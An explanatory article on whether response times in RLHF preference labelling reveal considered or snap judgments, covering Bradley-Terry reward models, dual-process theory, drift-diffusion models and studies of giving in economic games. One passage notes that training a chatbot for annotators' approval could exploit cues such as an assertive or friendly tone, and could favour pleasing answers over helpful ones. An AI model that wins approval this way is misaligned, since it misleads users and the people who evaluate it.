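# Can response times show whether human feedback is considered or a snap reaction?

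## What a response time is asked to show about human feedback

A response time is the time from when a set of options appears to the click or key press that records a person's choice. Psychologists have used such measurements since the mid-nineteenth century to study mental processes they cannot observe directly. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared how long people took to make a simple reaction with how long they took when they also had to choose, and treated the difference as the time spent choosing. Later experiments undermined this method because adding a choice to a task could also change the other steps.

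Companies that develop chatbots pay or ask annotators to judge very large numbers of AI outputs, often by picking the better of two answers, and train their models on the results. The software that displays the answers can time every pick, though developers seldom keep or use the times. A response time would be valuable if it showed whether the annotator had thought the choice through. But people commonly interpret a short time in two conflicting ways, as a sign that the annotator strongly preferred one answer or that the annotator hardly thought about either.

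### How choices train a reward model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to refreeze raw chicken that thawed in the refrigerator. Answer A correctly states that it is safe but that the texture suffers. Answer B states that nobody should ever refreeze chicken. An annotator sees the answers side by side and clicks on A after 8 seconds.

That click is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. First, annotators compare pairs of answers. Developers then use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers annotators will pick and can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores. The reward model also scores many answers that no annotator saw, so a flaw in the annotators'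 choices can distort those scores too.

Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks A. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. If the annotator in the first example clicks on A, training slightly widens the gap between the two scores, in proportion to the 27% chance the formula gave B. A click on B would instead narrow it, in proportion to the 73% chance given to A.

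Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions needed for the Bradley-Terry formula to describe annotators. Each answer is assumed to have a fixed value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the answer with the higher total. The biases vary randomly, and the differences between them follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. The formula doesn't represent how an annotator arrived at a choice. The data don't record it either, because each record in the standard format holds only a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one.

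The label also omits preference strength, or how much better one option seems to the person than the other. An annotator clicks on A whether it seems far better or barely better. Repeating the comparison enough times would reveal the difference, since people pick a clearly better option more consistently. One chatbot ranking that Sun and colleagues discuss drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with over 26,000 per model on average. But in reward modelling, an answer typically appears in a single comparison. Response times appeal to people who build reward models in large part because they would add a second measurement to that comparison.

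### Considered judgments and snap reactions

A considered judgment is one that a person would keep after more thought and relevant information, however long they took to reach it. A snap reaction is a first response given without weighing the reasons. Deliberation is effortful reasoning, which can confirm or replace a first response.

A choice is "considered" if it would last and "snap" if it was made on impulse, so one click can be both. If the annotator picked A on impulse but would pick it again after reading official food-safety advice, the snap reaction was also a considered judgment. A choice that would last is probably worth having for training however it was made, while a choice the annotator would withdraw is harmful.

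Such choices exist, though it is harder to establish how common they are. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a standard friendly greeting three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because the reply looked balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues blame snap judgments partly on time pressure, but that can hardly explain all of these differences. A greeting contains almost nothing to weigh, so even an hour of deliberation might not produce a stable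 score for it. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many comparisons do reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer.

A more direct check is to ask people the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of chatbot answers without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small, but the researchers found the weaker preferences unreliable enough that they tested their models only on pairs in which the annotator had called one answer "much better".

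A stable judgment is not necessarily a considered one, because the annotator may lack the relevant information both times. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces this weakness to the design of RLHF, in which annotators make quick, local comparisons far removed from any later use of the answers, so training favours whatever wins immediate approval. *RLHS* (2025) compared such training with a method that uses simulated hindsight about what an answer leads to. Immediate feedback led to higher satisfaction at the time, but hindsight feedback led to better ratings afterwards and greater benefit to the user, and annotators would not have gained that hindsight by taking a few more seconds to respond.

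### Why time is a tempting sign

Recording response times requires no extra questions, whereas repeating a question three days later or asking annotators for their reasons costs money. Annotators also don't have to notice the measurement, so they have one less chance to exaggerate how carefully they worked.

It also fits a widespread belief about good thinking. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, ran 13 studies, eleven with human participants and two with versions of ChatGPT. Participants read short descriptions of people who reasoned either quickly and intuitively or slowly and with effort, and whose past answers had been mostly right, mostly wrong or of unstated quality. They rated the slow reasoners more highly even when accuracy was equal. Participants still preferred slow reasoners when they had to answer against a deadline or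 while memorising a pattern, so the preference itself seems to be intuitive. However, the descriptions concerned complex reasoning problems. De Neys and Raoelison note that people may favour intuition for subjective choices such as whom to date, and comparing chatbot answers often involves both fact and taste.

Researchers who manage annotators act on a modest version of the belief when they reject very fast work. The quality checks in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of commonsense judgments about duration, included a minimum of 5 seconds per task, which the annotator with the chicken question would have met.

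### Intuitive and deliberate processes

The scientific version of the contrast comes from dual-process theories, which hold that two types of mental process contribute to judgment. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call them Type 1 (roughly, intuition) and Type 2 (roughly, reflection). Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever their trigger appears, and they make little demand on working memory, the limited capacity to hold and work with information in mind. Type 2 processes need working memory, and they let a person reason about a supposition without confusing it with reality. An annotator who recoils at the words "refreeze raw chicken" is using Type 1 processing. An annotator who imagines that the chicken was thawed on the kitchen counter instead, and asks whether answer A would still hold, is using Type 2.

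Speed is not part of these definitions. Evans and Stanovich list it as a typical correlate, a feature that often accompanies a type of process but isn't essential to it. They consider it a fallacy to infer Type 1 processing from speed alone, and they point out that people can do Type 2 reasoning quickly and casually as well as slowly and carefully.

Dual-process theorists do not all agree that intuition and deliberation each produce their own answers. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, rejects that idea, though he treats it as undisputed that deliberation by definition takes more time and effort. In one of his examples, people choose a tray, draw a marble from it and win a prize if the marble is red. The small tray holds 1 red marble among 10, the large tray 9 among 100. Many people prefer the large tray because it contains more red marbles, although the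 small one offers the better chance (10% against 9%). The traditional explanation is that only deliberation can reach the right answer. De Neys reviews the evidence on logical, moral and cooperative decisions and finds no solid ground for tying an answer exclusively to one process. Defining deliberation by time does not give a usable cut-off either, because, as De Neys and Raoelison acknowledge, no established deadline separates responses with deliberation from responses without it.

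Some psychologists doubt that two kinds of process are needed to explain intuitive and deliberate decisions. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for*, asked 128 people to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical stocks on the advice of four experts whose past accuracy was shown. They told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The reflective group took longer and chose better by a rational standard. Yet a single mathematical model, in which all the advice interacts until one option fits it best, gave the best account of most participants in both groups. The reflective group's longer times were therefore not evidence of a switch to step-by-step reasoning.

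### Considered, slow, correct and confident

A response time measures only slowness, although everyday praise of careful thinking often groups "slow" with "deliberate" and "considered". A slow response need not involve deliberation. De Neys and Raoelison made some participants wait at least 20 seconds before rating, but cautioned that the delay gave them time to deliberate without necessarily making them deliberate more. A considered judgment can also be fast. Evans and Stanovich count rules that people have practised until they run automatically as autonomous processes, so a food-safety inspector might recognise at a glance that answer A is better and never have cause to change the choice.

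Whether a choice is considered is separate from whether it is correct. Evans and Stanovich stress that Type 1 processing can lead to right answers and Type 2 processing to biased ones. An annotator could spend two minutes recalling a parent's warnings about chicken and choose B. Many comparisons, such as between two poems or two styles of apology, may have no correct answer, though an annotator can still hold a considered preference.

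Confidence is more likely to mislead, because it can cut thinking short. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which people who felt more strongly that their first answer was right spent less time reasoning before they gave a final one. The response is fast whether that feeling is justified, as with the inspector, or only reflects how easily the answer came to mind.

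### Four explanations of 8 seconds

At least four things can make a response fast, and each has a counterpart that makes it slow.

| What varies | Fast answer | Slow answer |
|---|---|---|
| How the two options compare | Strong preference | Near-tie |
| The kind of thinking | Intuitive response | Deliberation |
| How much evidence the annotator requires | Low caution | High caution |
| What happens besides choosing | Not reading | Slow reading or a break |

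Recent methods for training reward models treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two limits. Strong evidence tends to reach a limit sooner. On this reading, the annotator took 8 seconds because B looked plainly wrong. If B had given the same advice as A in slightly different words, the pair would have been a near-tie, and the annotator might have gone back and forth for a minute before narrowly preferring A. That choice would have involved more thought than the 8-second one but shown a weaker preference.

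An intuitive response can be just as quick when neither answer is clearly better, perhaps because A sounded friendlier. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) surveys research finding that people overestimate the factual accuracy of assertive answers and prefer answers that agree with them, which gives reason to worry about such cues. According to Evans and Stanovich, intuition serves people worst when someone else has learned which simple cues trigger it and uses those cues for advantage, as advertisers do. Training a chatbot to win annotators' approval could create a similar situation without anyone intending it. An annotator who noticed the friendly tone, set it aside and compared the advice would have needed more time, and might still have chosen A.

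Caution depends more on the annotator than on the pair of answers. An annotator who earns a fixed sum per comparison has a reason to choose at the first hint that one answer is better, while one who fears having careless work rejected may reread both answers even after the choice is clear. Low caution should shorten an annotator's response times on both easy and hard pairs. A researcher might be able to detect this pattern in a few hundred responses from the same annotator, but not in a single 8-second response.

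Finally, the annotator may not have read the answers. Eight seconds is ample for reading two short sentences but implausibly short for two full pages. Reading speed also varies from person to person. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) kept the ratings of one very fast annotator of short stories, partly because this person was a professional reader with a steady pace. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to estimate preference strength, accounts for differences in annotators' usual speed and notes that they may skim or skip parts of long texts. An annotator who takes four minutes may be reading in a second language or may have stopped to answer the phone.

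## How the drift-diffusion model produces a choice and a time

The drift-diffusion model quantifies three of the four explanations of the annotator's 8 seconds. The drift represents preference strength, the boundary represents caution, and the non-decision time represents the time spent on anything other than choosing. The model has no parameter for whether the annotator thought intuitively or deliberately.

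The mathematics goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked out in the 1940s how long an investigator should keep collecting data before deciding between two hypotheses. Psychologists took up the idea in the 1960s, and Roger Ratcliff applied it to memory in 1978. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) review the idea's history in psychology in *Diffusion Decision Model*. Many experiments used questions with a right answer, such as whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right. When people choose between snacks or chatbot answers, the evidence is their own developing sense of how much they value each option.

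### From evidence to a click

Suppose the annotator has read both answers to the chicken question. The model represents the decision as a running total of evidence, which rises when the evidence favours answer A and falls when it favours answer B. In the basic version, the total starts at 0, and the annotator picks A if it reaches the upper limit, +b, or B if it reaches the lower limit, −b.

The drift, v, is the average change in the total per unit of time. It is positive if the annotator values A more. Random noise also pushes the total up and down, perhaps because attention moves from one sentence to another or because considerations come to mind in a random order. "Unit noise" means that over a time t the noise adds a random amount with an average of 0 and a variance of t. Fixing the noise doesn't make the model less general, because doubling the drift, the boundary and the noise together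 would leave every choice and time the same.

At first, the noise outweighs the drift. With v = 1, a step of 0.01 units of time adds 0.01 to the total on average, but the noise in that step has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as much. Over a hundred such steps, the drift adds 1, while the noise partly cancels out and has a standard deviation of 1. So the preference shows only gradually, and sometimes the total hits the wrong limit first. In the model, a person can therefore pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without changing their mind about the value of either.

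The recorded response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) makes the common assumption that the non-decision time is the same for all of a person's choices. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often make this assumption for pictures, but with language the non-decision time may depend on the text.

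### The two formulas

For the basic model, the probability of choosing A and the average decision time are:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

Mean decision time = b × tanh(bv) / v, or b² when v = 0

The term tanh(bv) is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B, so the second formula can be derived from the first. By the time the annotator decides, the drift has moved the total by an average of v multiplied by the mean decision time. The total ends at either +b or −b, so its average final value is also b multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. Setting these amounts equal and dividing by v gives the formula. With b = 1 and v = 1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the mean decision time is 0.76.

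Suppose one unit of time lasts 4 seconds and the annotator spends 5 seconds reading and clicking. A mean decision time of 0.76 units is then about 3 seconds, so the mean response time is about 8 seconds.

| Drift (v) | Boundary (b) | Probability of choosing A | Mean decision time | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 9.0 seconds |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 8.0 seconds |
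| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 6.9 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.05 | 17.2 seconds |

The formula for the choice probability is the Bradley–Terry model, with 2bv as the difference between the two scores. Sawarni and colleagues and Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, both point out that without the response times, the drift-diffusion model is the same model that reward training already uses. The drift-diffusion model adds an account of how long choices take.

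Decision times are most useful when the annotator almost always makes the same choice. If v rises from 2 to 4 while b stays at 1, the probability of choosing A goes from 0.98 to 0.9997. An annotator who judged the pair fifty times might well choose A every time at either value of v. But the mean decision time falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.25.

### Strong preference or low caution

The second and fourth rows of the table describe two annotators who both pick A 88% of the time. One has a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1, and takes 8 seconds on average. The other has half the drift and twice the boundary, and takes 17 seconds. A reward model trained only on their choices could not distinguish them, because the probability of picking A depends only on the product of b and v.

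Caution can also slow down an annotator whose preference is just as strong. With v = 1 and b = 2, the mean response time is about 12.7 seconds and the probability of choosing A is 0.98. This annotator values the two answers in the same way as the 8-second annotator, but takes longer and chooses more consistently. Anyone who read the longer time as a sign of a near-tie would greatly underestimate the strength of the preference.

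An observer can separate the two quantities with enough repetitions. A choice probability of 0.88 means that b multiplied by v is 1. A mean decision time of 3.05 then means that b divided by v is 4, since 3.05 is 4 times 0.76. Only b = 2 and v = 0.5 satisfy both conditions. This calculation uses averages, which can't be estimated from a single click. The observer must also know the non-decision time, because 4 extra seconds of reading would otherwise look like extra caution or a weaker preference.

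Individual response times also vary widely in the model. For the annotator with v = 1 and b = 1, the decision time has a standard deviation of 0.58, or 2.3 seconds. About one response in ten would take longer than 11 seconds, even with the same annotator and the same answers. The average response times for the near-tie and the strong preference in the table differ by only 2.1 seconds. So even if every assumption held, one response time would be weak evidence about preference strength.

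### Fast and slow answers to the same comparison

If the annotator judges the chicken pair hundreds of times with v and b fixed, the slower choices in the basic model are no more likely to be A than the faster ones. The annotator picks A 88% of the time in both groups, because choice and time are independent once v and b are fixed.

The reason is that every path along which the total evidence reaches +b has a mirror image, the same path flipped upside down, that reaches −b at the same moment. The drift makes the upward path exp(2bv) times as likely as its mirror image, however long the path is. With b = 1 and v = 1, the odds in favour of A are therefore about 7.4 to 1, whether the choice comes at 6, 8 or 20 seconds.

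Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, explain the result as a balance between two effects. People who take longer gather more evidence, which would make them more accurate if someone else had set their stopping time. But in this model people choose when to stop, and they stop early only when the first evidence is unusually one-sided. With a constant boundary the two effects cancel exactly, so an annotator who decides after 6 seconds does so with the same net evidence, b, as one who decides after 20.

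In experiments on preferences, Fudenberg and colleagues count a choice as accurate, or correct, if the person picks the option they rated higher beforehand.

### Slow errors and fast errors

Experiments often contradict this independence. In many perception tasks, wrong answers take longer on average than right ones. Letting the drift vary from one decision to the next can reproduce that pattern.

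Suppose an annotator judges many pairs, half of them clear (v = 2) and half near-ties (v = 0.1), with b = 1 throughout. Decisions that take 0.2 units of time come mostly from the clear pairs, and 86% of them favour the option the annotator values more. Decisions that take 2 units come almost entirely from the near-ties, and only 58% of them favour that option. Within each kind of pair, fast and slow decisions are still equally accurate. The fast decisions are more accurate overall because they come mostly from easier pairs, so making the annotator hurry would not improve the slow ones.

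Reward models are trained on mixtures of this kind. If the drift-diffusion model is roughly right, fast choices in such a dataset should be more reliable on average than slow ones, provided the annotators are equally cautious and all read the answers. An annotator's drift for a single pair could also vary, for instance if they feel strongly about food waste one day and hardly think of it on another.

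Fast errors arise if the starting point varies. Suppose v = 1 and b = 1, but the total sometimes starts halfway towards B because the annotator expects the right-hand answer to be better. The annotator then picks B 36% of the time, compared with 3% after a start halfway towards A. Most mistaken choices of B therefore start close to B's limit, and they tend to be quick because the total has little distance to cover. People who distrust fast answers seem to have something like this in mind, although in the model these errors come from an expectation the annotator held before the comparison began.

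A starting point that always favours the same side can look like a preference. If the annotator is indifferent (v = 0) but always starts halfway towards the answer on the left, they choose it 75% of the time, and the mean decision time falls from 1 to 0.75. Showing the two answers in random order keeps this habit from favouring either answer across many annotators, but it cannot remove its effect on a single choice.

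Variable drifts and starting points make the model much more flexible, which helps it fit data. Fudenberg and colleagues object that these additions lack a natural interpretation and that nobody has derived them from how a person would best learn about the options.

### Boundaries that fall over time

The main alternative assumption is that the boundary shrinks while a person is deciding, which is called a collapsing boundary. Fudenberg and colleagues derive it by working out when a person should stop thinking if each moment of thought lowers their utility by the same amount.

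The best boundary depends on what the person believes at the start. A constant boundary is best for someone who knows how much better one option is but not which one it is. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, this person concludes that it was all noise and in effect starts again. But an annotator starting a new pair of answers usually doesn't know whether the difference will be large or small. A long stretch of balanced evidence then suggests a near-tie, and choosing the better of two almost equal answers is hardly worth more time. The best boundary for this annotator therefore shrinks towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t.

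Speed and accuracy are then no longer independent. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for any boundary of equal height on both sides, accuracy on a given comparison rises or falls over time exactly when the boundary does. If v = 1 and the boundary has dropped from 1 to 0.5 by the time the annotator chooses, the annotator has a 73% chance of picking the preferred answer, instead of 88%. With a falling boundary, a slow choice would often mean that the annotator had given up looking for a difference.

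The theory also gives a reason why caution varies. When time is more valuable, people should set a lower boundary, decide sooner and make more mistakes. Fudenberg and colleagues also expect a person to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in value is the same, because house values vary more and so leave more to learn. An annotator might likewise spend longer comparing two medical answers than two jokes, even if the preference is equally strong.

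However, assuming that people stop at the best moment rules out almost no boundaries by itself. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that any boundary would be best if the penalty for taking longer changed in the right way during the decision. Researchers therefore have to learn the boundary's shape from data.

### How well the model fits choices based on value

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which hungry people choose snacks. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, compared four versions of the model on food choices under high and low time pressure. A version with seven parameters fitted both choices and times accurately in both conditions. Time pressure mainly changed the height of the boundary and the variability of the drift. The change in boundary height is expected if the boundary measures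 caution, since people in a hurry settle for less evidence. But the formulas above have only two parameters, so the good fit does not carry over to the simple version that reward-model researchers tend to use.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether the boundary is constant, using data from an earlier experiment. The 39 participants had not eaten for three hours. They rated 70 foods from −10 to +10, made about 100 choices between pairs, and then had to stay for half an hour with the food they had picked in one randomly selected choice. Fudenberg and colleagues used the difference between two ratings as the drift and estimated each person's boundary. A falling boundary fitted significantly better than a constant one for all but three participants.

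The raw times give less decisive support. Only 12 of the 39 participants had statistically significant differences between their average times for correct and incorrect choices, though all 12 were faster when correct. Seven took longer on correct choices, but none of those differences was significant. Most people made few errors, which makes such differences hard to detect. The estimates also treat the ratings as exact measures of value. In *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues avoid this by estimating drifts, boundaries and values directly from choices and times.

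*Testing the drift-diffusion model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter test of whether any drift-diffusion model could have produced the data. The test allows the boundary to take almost any shape. In such a model, the odds of choosing A at time t depend only on the drift multiplied by the height of the boundary at that moment. A researcher can therefore estimate the boundary from how the odds change with time, and the drift from how lopsided and how quick the choices are. The researcher then simulates decisions with these estimates and checks whether the simulated response times match the real ones.

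The model has to be compared with the full distribution of response times. A model with a constant boundary can match any single pair of average choice and average time, so matching both averages doesn't test it. With several options, the boundary should also be the same for every pair, and the drifts should add up. For example, if the drift is 0.5 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C, it should be 1.2 for A over C.

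Fudenberg and colleagues tried their test only on simulated data, and even there it needed many decisions. They simulated sets of 1,000 decisions about one comparison, using a model with a constant boundary. The test should wrongly reject 5% of such sets. When they let the estimated boundary change slope twice, it rejected 8% or 11%, depending on how finely they divided the response times. With 250 decisions per set, it wrongly rejected 17%. They also simulated a process in which no evidence accumulates. The test always detected this when they required a constant boundary, but only 28% of the time when they let the boundary change slope.

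Reading makes the problem worse because it can make the non-decision time vary unpredictably. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that nobody can then separate the non-decision time from the boundary without making assumptions about the boundary's shape.

### What times reveal without the full model

Some conclusions hold without most of these assumptions. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021) assumes only that a person's preference fluctuates and that a stronger preference at the moment of choosing leads to a faster choice. A 1937 study found this link between strength and speed for favourite colours, and people also take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close. The link implies, oddly, that people spend the most time on the decisions that matter least to them.

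We can learn little from choices alone if preferences can fluctuate in any way. An annotator who picks A in 60 of 100 repetitions may still value B more on average, if they lean slightly towards A in those 60 cases and strongly towards B in the other 40. Response times can rule this out, because strong leanings towards B would produce very fast choices of B.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into an exact condition on a running count of the choices, from fastest to slowest. If A is never behind B in the count, the annotator values A at least as much as B on average, whatever form the fluctuations take. If B leads 20 to 10 among the choices made within 5 seconds, the condition fails and the preference remains uncertain, even if A leads 60 to 40 once all choices are counted. Drift-diffusion models with constant or collapsing boundaries always satisfy the condition for the option with the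 higher value, so a researcher who believes in one of these models can still use the condition to identify that option.

If the fluctuations are also symmetric around their average, response times can rank two options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose the annotator picks A over C in 80 of 100 repetitions. C is ahead in the other 20, so by symmetry A's lead is more than twice its average in about 20 repetitions as well. Those 20 choices of A are the fastest quarter of the 80, so the slowest time among them corresponds to a lead of twice the average.

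If the annotator picks A over D in only 60 of 100 repetitions, the same reasoning points to the fastest two-thirds of the choices of A, because the 40 choices of D are two-thirds of 60. Suppose the fastest quarter of the choices of A over C took up to 4 seconds, and the fastest two-thirds of the choices of A over D took up to 9 seconds. A's average lead over C is then larger than its lead over D, so the annotator should prefer D to C. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that comparing average or median times would not justify this conclusion, because the right cut-off depends on how often A wins. Finding that cut-off takes many choices on the same pair, but a reward-model dataset typically contains only one choice per pair.

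## Why a fast choice need not be an intuitive one

Economists and psychologists were using response times to study whether people are generous by impulse more than a decade before researchers began feeding annotators' response times into reward models. One of their main tools was the public goods game. In the version used in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012), four strangers each received 40 units of money and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each unit a person gave returned half a unit to every player, including the giver. A person always earned more by keeping everything, but the group earned most if everyone gave everything.

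When participants chose their own pace, those who decided faster gave more. Rand and colleagues took this as a sign that people's first impulse is to give and that deliberation makes them greedier. Everyday life could explain such an impulse. Helping others usually benefits the helper in the long run, because people have reputations to keep and institutions punish cheats (Evans and Rand, 2018, *Cooperation and decision time*). In an anonymous game played once, the habit costs money, but people have to stop and think to notice this.

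Other researchers found the same link when people started with unequal sums, according to the review in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time* (Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund, 2018). Cappelen and colleagues reported a similar result in *Fairness is intuitive*. In the dictator game, where one person divides money with a recipient who has no say, people made fair divisions faster than selfish ones.

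### From "intuitive is fast" to "fast is intuitive"

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intuitive decisions usually take less time than deliberate ones.
2. People who gave decided faster than people who kept their money.
3. Therefore, giving was more intuitive than keeping.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in a commentary on *Fairness is intuitive*, call this mistake a reverse inference fallacy. Flu usually causes a fever, for example, but many people with a fever don't have flu.

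A short response time is evidence of an intuitive choice only to the extent that deliberate choices are rarely fast. Suppose that half of all choices are intuitive, and that 80% of intuitive choices and 60% of deliberate ones take less than 10 seconds. A response time under 10 seconds would then raise the probability that a choice was intuitive only from 50% to 57%.

Even the fair choices in the dictator game, which were faster, took 38.4 seconds on average, compared with 48.5 for selfish ones, and Myrseth and Wollbrant point out that a few seconds may be enough for conscious reflection. They describe how someone might first feel inclined to keep the money, decide after some thought to share it, and decide after more thought to keep it. If many people went through these stages and some stopped earlier than others, fair choices would be faster than selfish ones even though everyone's first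 impulse was selfish. People can also weigh reasons quickly. *Beyond the Surface* (2024) describes an experiment in which most people combined several pieces of information, giving more weight to the more important ones, in a median time of less than three seconds.

Other studies found the opposite link. *Cognitive conflict in social dilemmas* (Kieslich and Hilbig, 2014) cites a dictator game in which faster participants made more selfish choices. In *Giving is a question of time*, Lohse, Goeschl and Diederich timed more than 3,400 members of the general population who could contribute to a real public good. Contributors took 40% longer on average than people who gave nothing. The researchers used the same kind of evidence to reach the opposite conclusion about human nature, associating giving with deliberation and free-riding with intuition.

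### How the price of giving changes which choice is faster

The drift-diffusion model can produce both results without any difference in how people think. Suppose everyone has a boundary of 1, but half have a drift of +1.5, a strong leaning towards giving, and half have a drift of −0.5, a weaker leaning towards keeping. Under the basic model's formulas, the generous half give 95% of the time and take 0.60 units of time on average, while the other half give 27% of the time and take 0.92. Within each half, giving and keeping take equally long. But most of the people who give come from the fast half, and nearly all of those who keep come from the slow half, so giving takes 0.67 on average and keeping takes 0.90.

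Now make giving dearer, so that everyone's drift falls by 1. The two average times swap.

| Price of giving | The two drifts | Share who give | Mean time when giving | Mean time when keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.5 and −0.5 | 61% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Half a unit dearer | +1 and −1 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One unit dearer | +0.5 and −1.5 | 39% | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Everyone still gathers evidence in the same way and needs the same amount of it to decide. But anyone who assumed that fast choices are intuitive would conclude that the price rise had made giving calculated rather than impulsive.

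*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling, Hare and Fehr, 2015) looked for such a reversal in real decisions. Krajbich and colleagues analysed 175 people who each played the public goods game at three rates of return. Giving all 40 units would earn each group member, including the giver, 12 units at the lowest rate, 20 at the rate Rand and colleagues had used, and 36 at the highest. A player who kept all 40 would earn the others nothing. They then divided the players at each rate into a faster and a slower half.

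| Return to each player per unit given | Average share given | Share given by faster half | Share given by slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster people were more selfish when giving was expensive and more generous when it was cheap. If giving were the intuitive response regardless of the details of the game, the faster half should have given more at every rate of return. The result at the lowest return is very unlikely to be due to chance, while the one at the highest return is less secure (p = 0.03). At the original return, the difference was in the opposite direction to the one Rand and colleagues found, but it was not statistically significant. Krajbich and colleagues note that players in the original study gave slightly more than half their money on average and their own gave slightly less, which fits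 their explanation. However, both averages were so close to half that the explanation predicts little difference in speed either way.

The same problem arises when one person makes many decisions. Krajbich and colleagues also analysed 25 people who each made 70 choices between a selfish and a more generous division of money. The typical selfish choice took 2.8 seconds and the typical generous one 3.1, a statistically significant difference that could be mistaken for evidence of instinctive selfishness. Participants chose the selfish division 64% of the time, and the more often a person chose it, the slower their generous choices were compared with their selfish ones. People who chose each kind about equally often took about the same time over both.

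A mostly selfish person tends to be generous only when generosity costs little and helps the other person a lot. Even then the decision may be close, and close decisions are slow. To test this explanation, Krajbich and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much that participant valued money for the other person, and then calculated how strongly the participant preferred each chosen division. When preferences were equally strong, selfish and generous choices did not differ significantly in speed. With only 25 participants, though, the study could have missed a small difference.

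The selection of questions can make a choice look intuitive even when people's answers stay the same. In another dataset that Krajbich and colleagues used, 41 people chose 216 times between $25 at once and an equal or larger sum later. They took the immediate money 53% of the time, and their response times for the two options did not differ significantly. The researchers then kept only the 140 questions in which immediate payment was relatively attractive. On these, people took the immediate money 68% of the time and did so significantly faster than they chose to wait (1.15 seconds against 1.26), which made impatience look intuitive.

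A developer could make the same mistake with comparisons of chatbot answers. If annotators pick long answers faster than short ones, they may instinctively prefer long answers, or the long answers in that dataset may have been clearly better. The developer might find the opposite pattern with another chatbot whose long answers ramble.

Preference strength explains some results less well. *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* found that faster decisions went with greater giving only among people with generous personalities. The researchers suggest that these people give by default and that deliberation sometimes overrides this, though they accept that their correlations can't show it. Preference strength could also explain why generous people give quickly, but it predicts that selfish people will be quick to keep their money, and the study found no link between speed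 and giving among them. However, Evans and Rand cite other research in which selfish people decided faster when they kept their money.

### Being torn between two options

Rand himself later argued against inferring intuition from self-paced response times. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) attribute slow decisions to conflict, or being torn between helping oneself and helping others. In their first three studies, people who gave an intermediate amount took longer than people who gave very little or a great deal. Evans and Rand show the same pattern in the combined data of 1,454 people. Fast decisions will therefore be mostly generous if many participants give everything and few give nothing, and mostly selfish if the proportions are reversed. Cooperation among strangers is more common in the United States than in India, which may also explain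 why Americans choose cooperation faster than Indians do in research that Evans and Rand cite.

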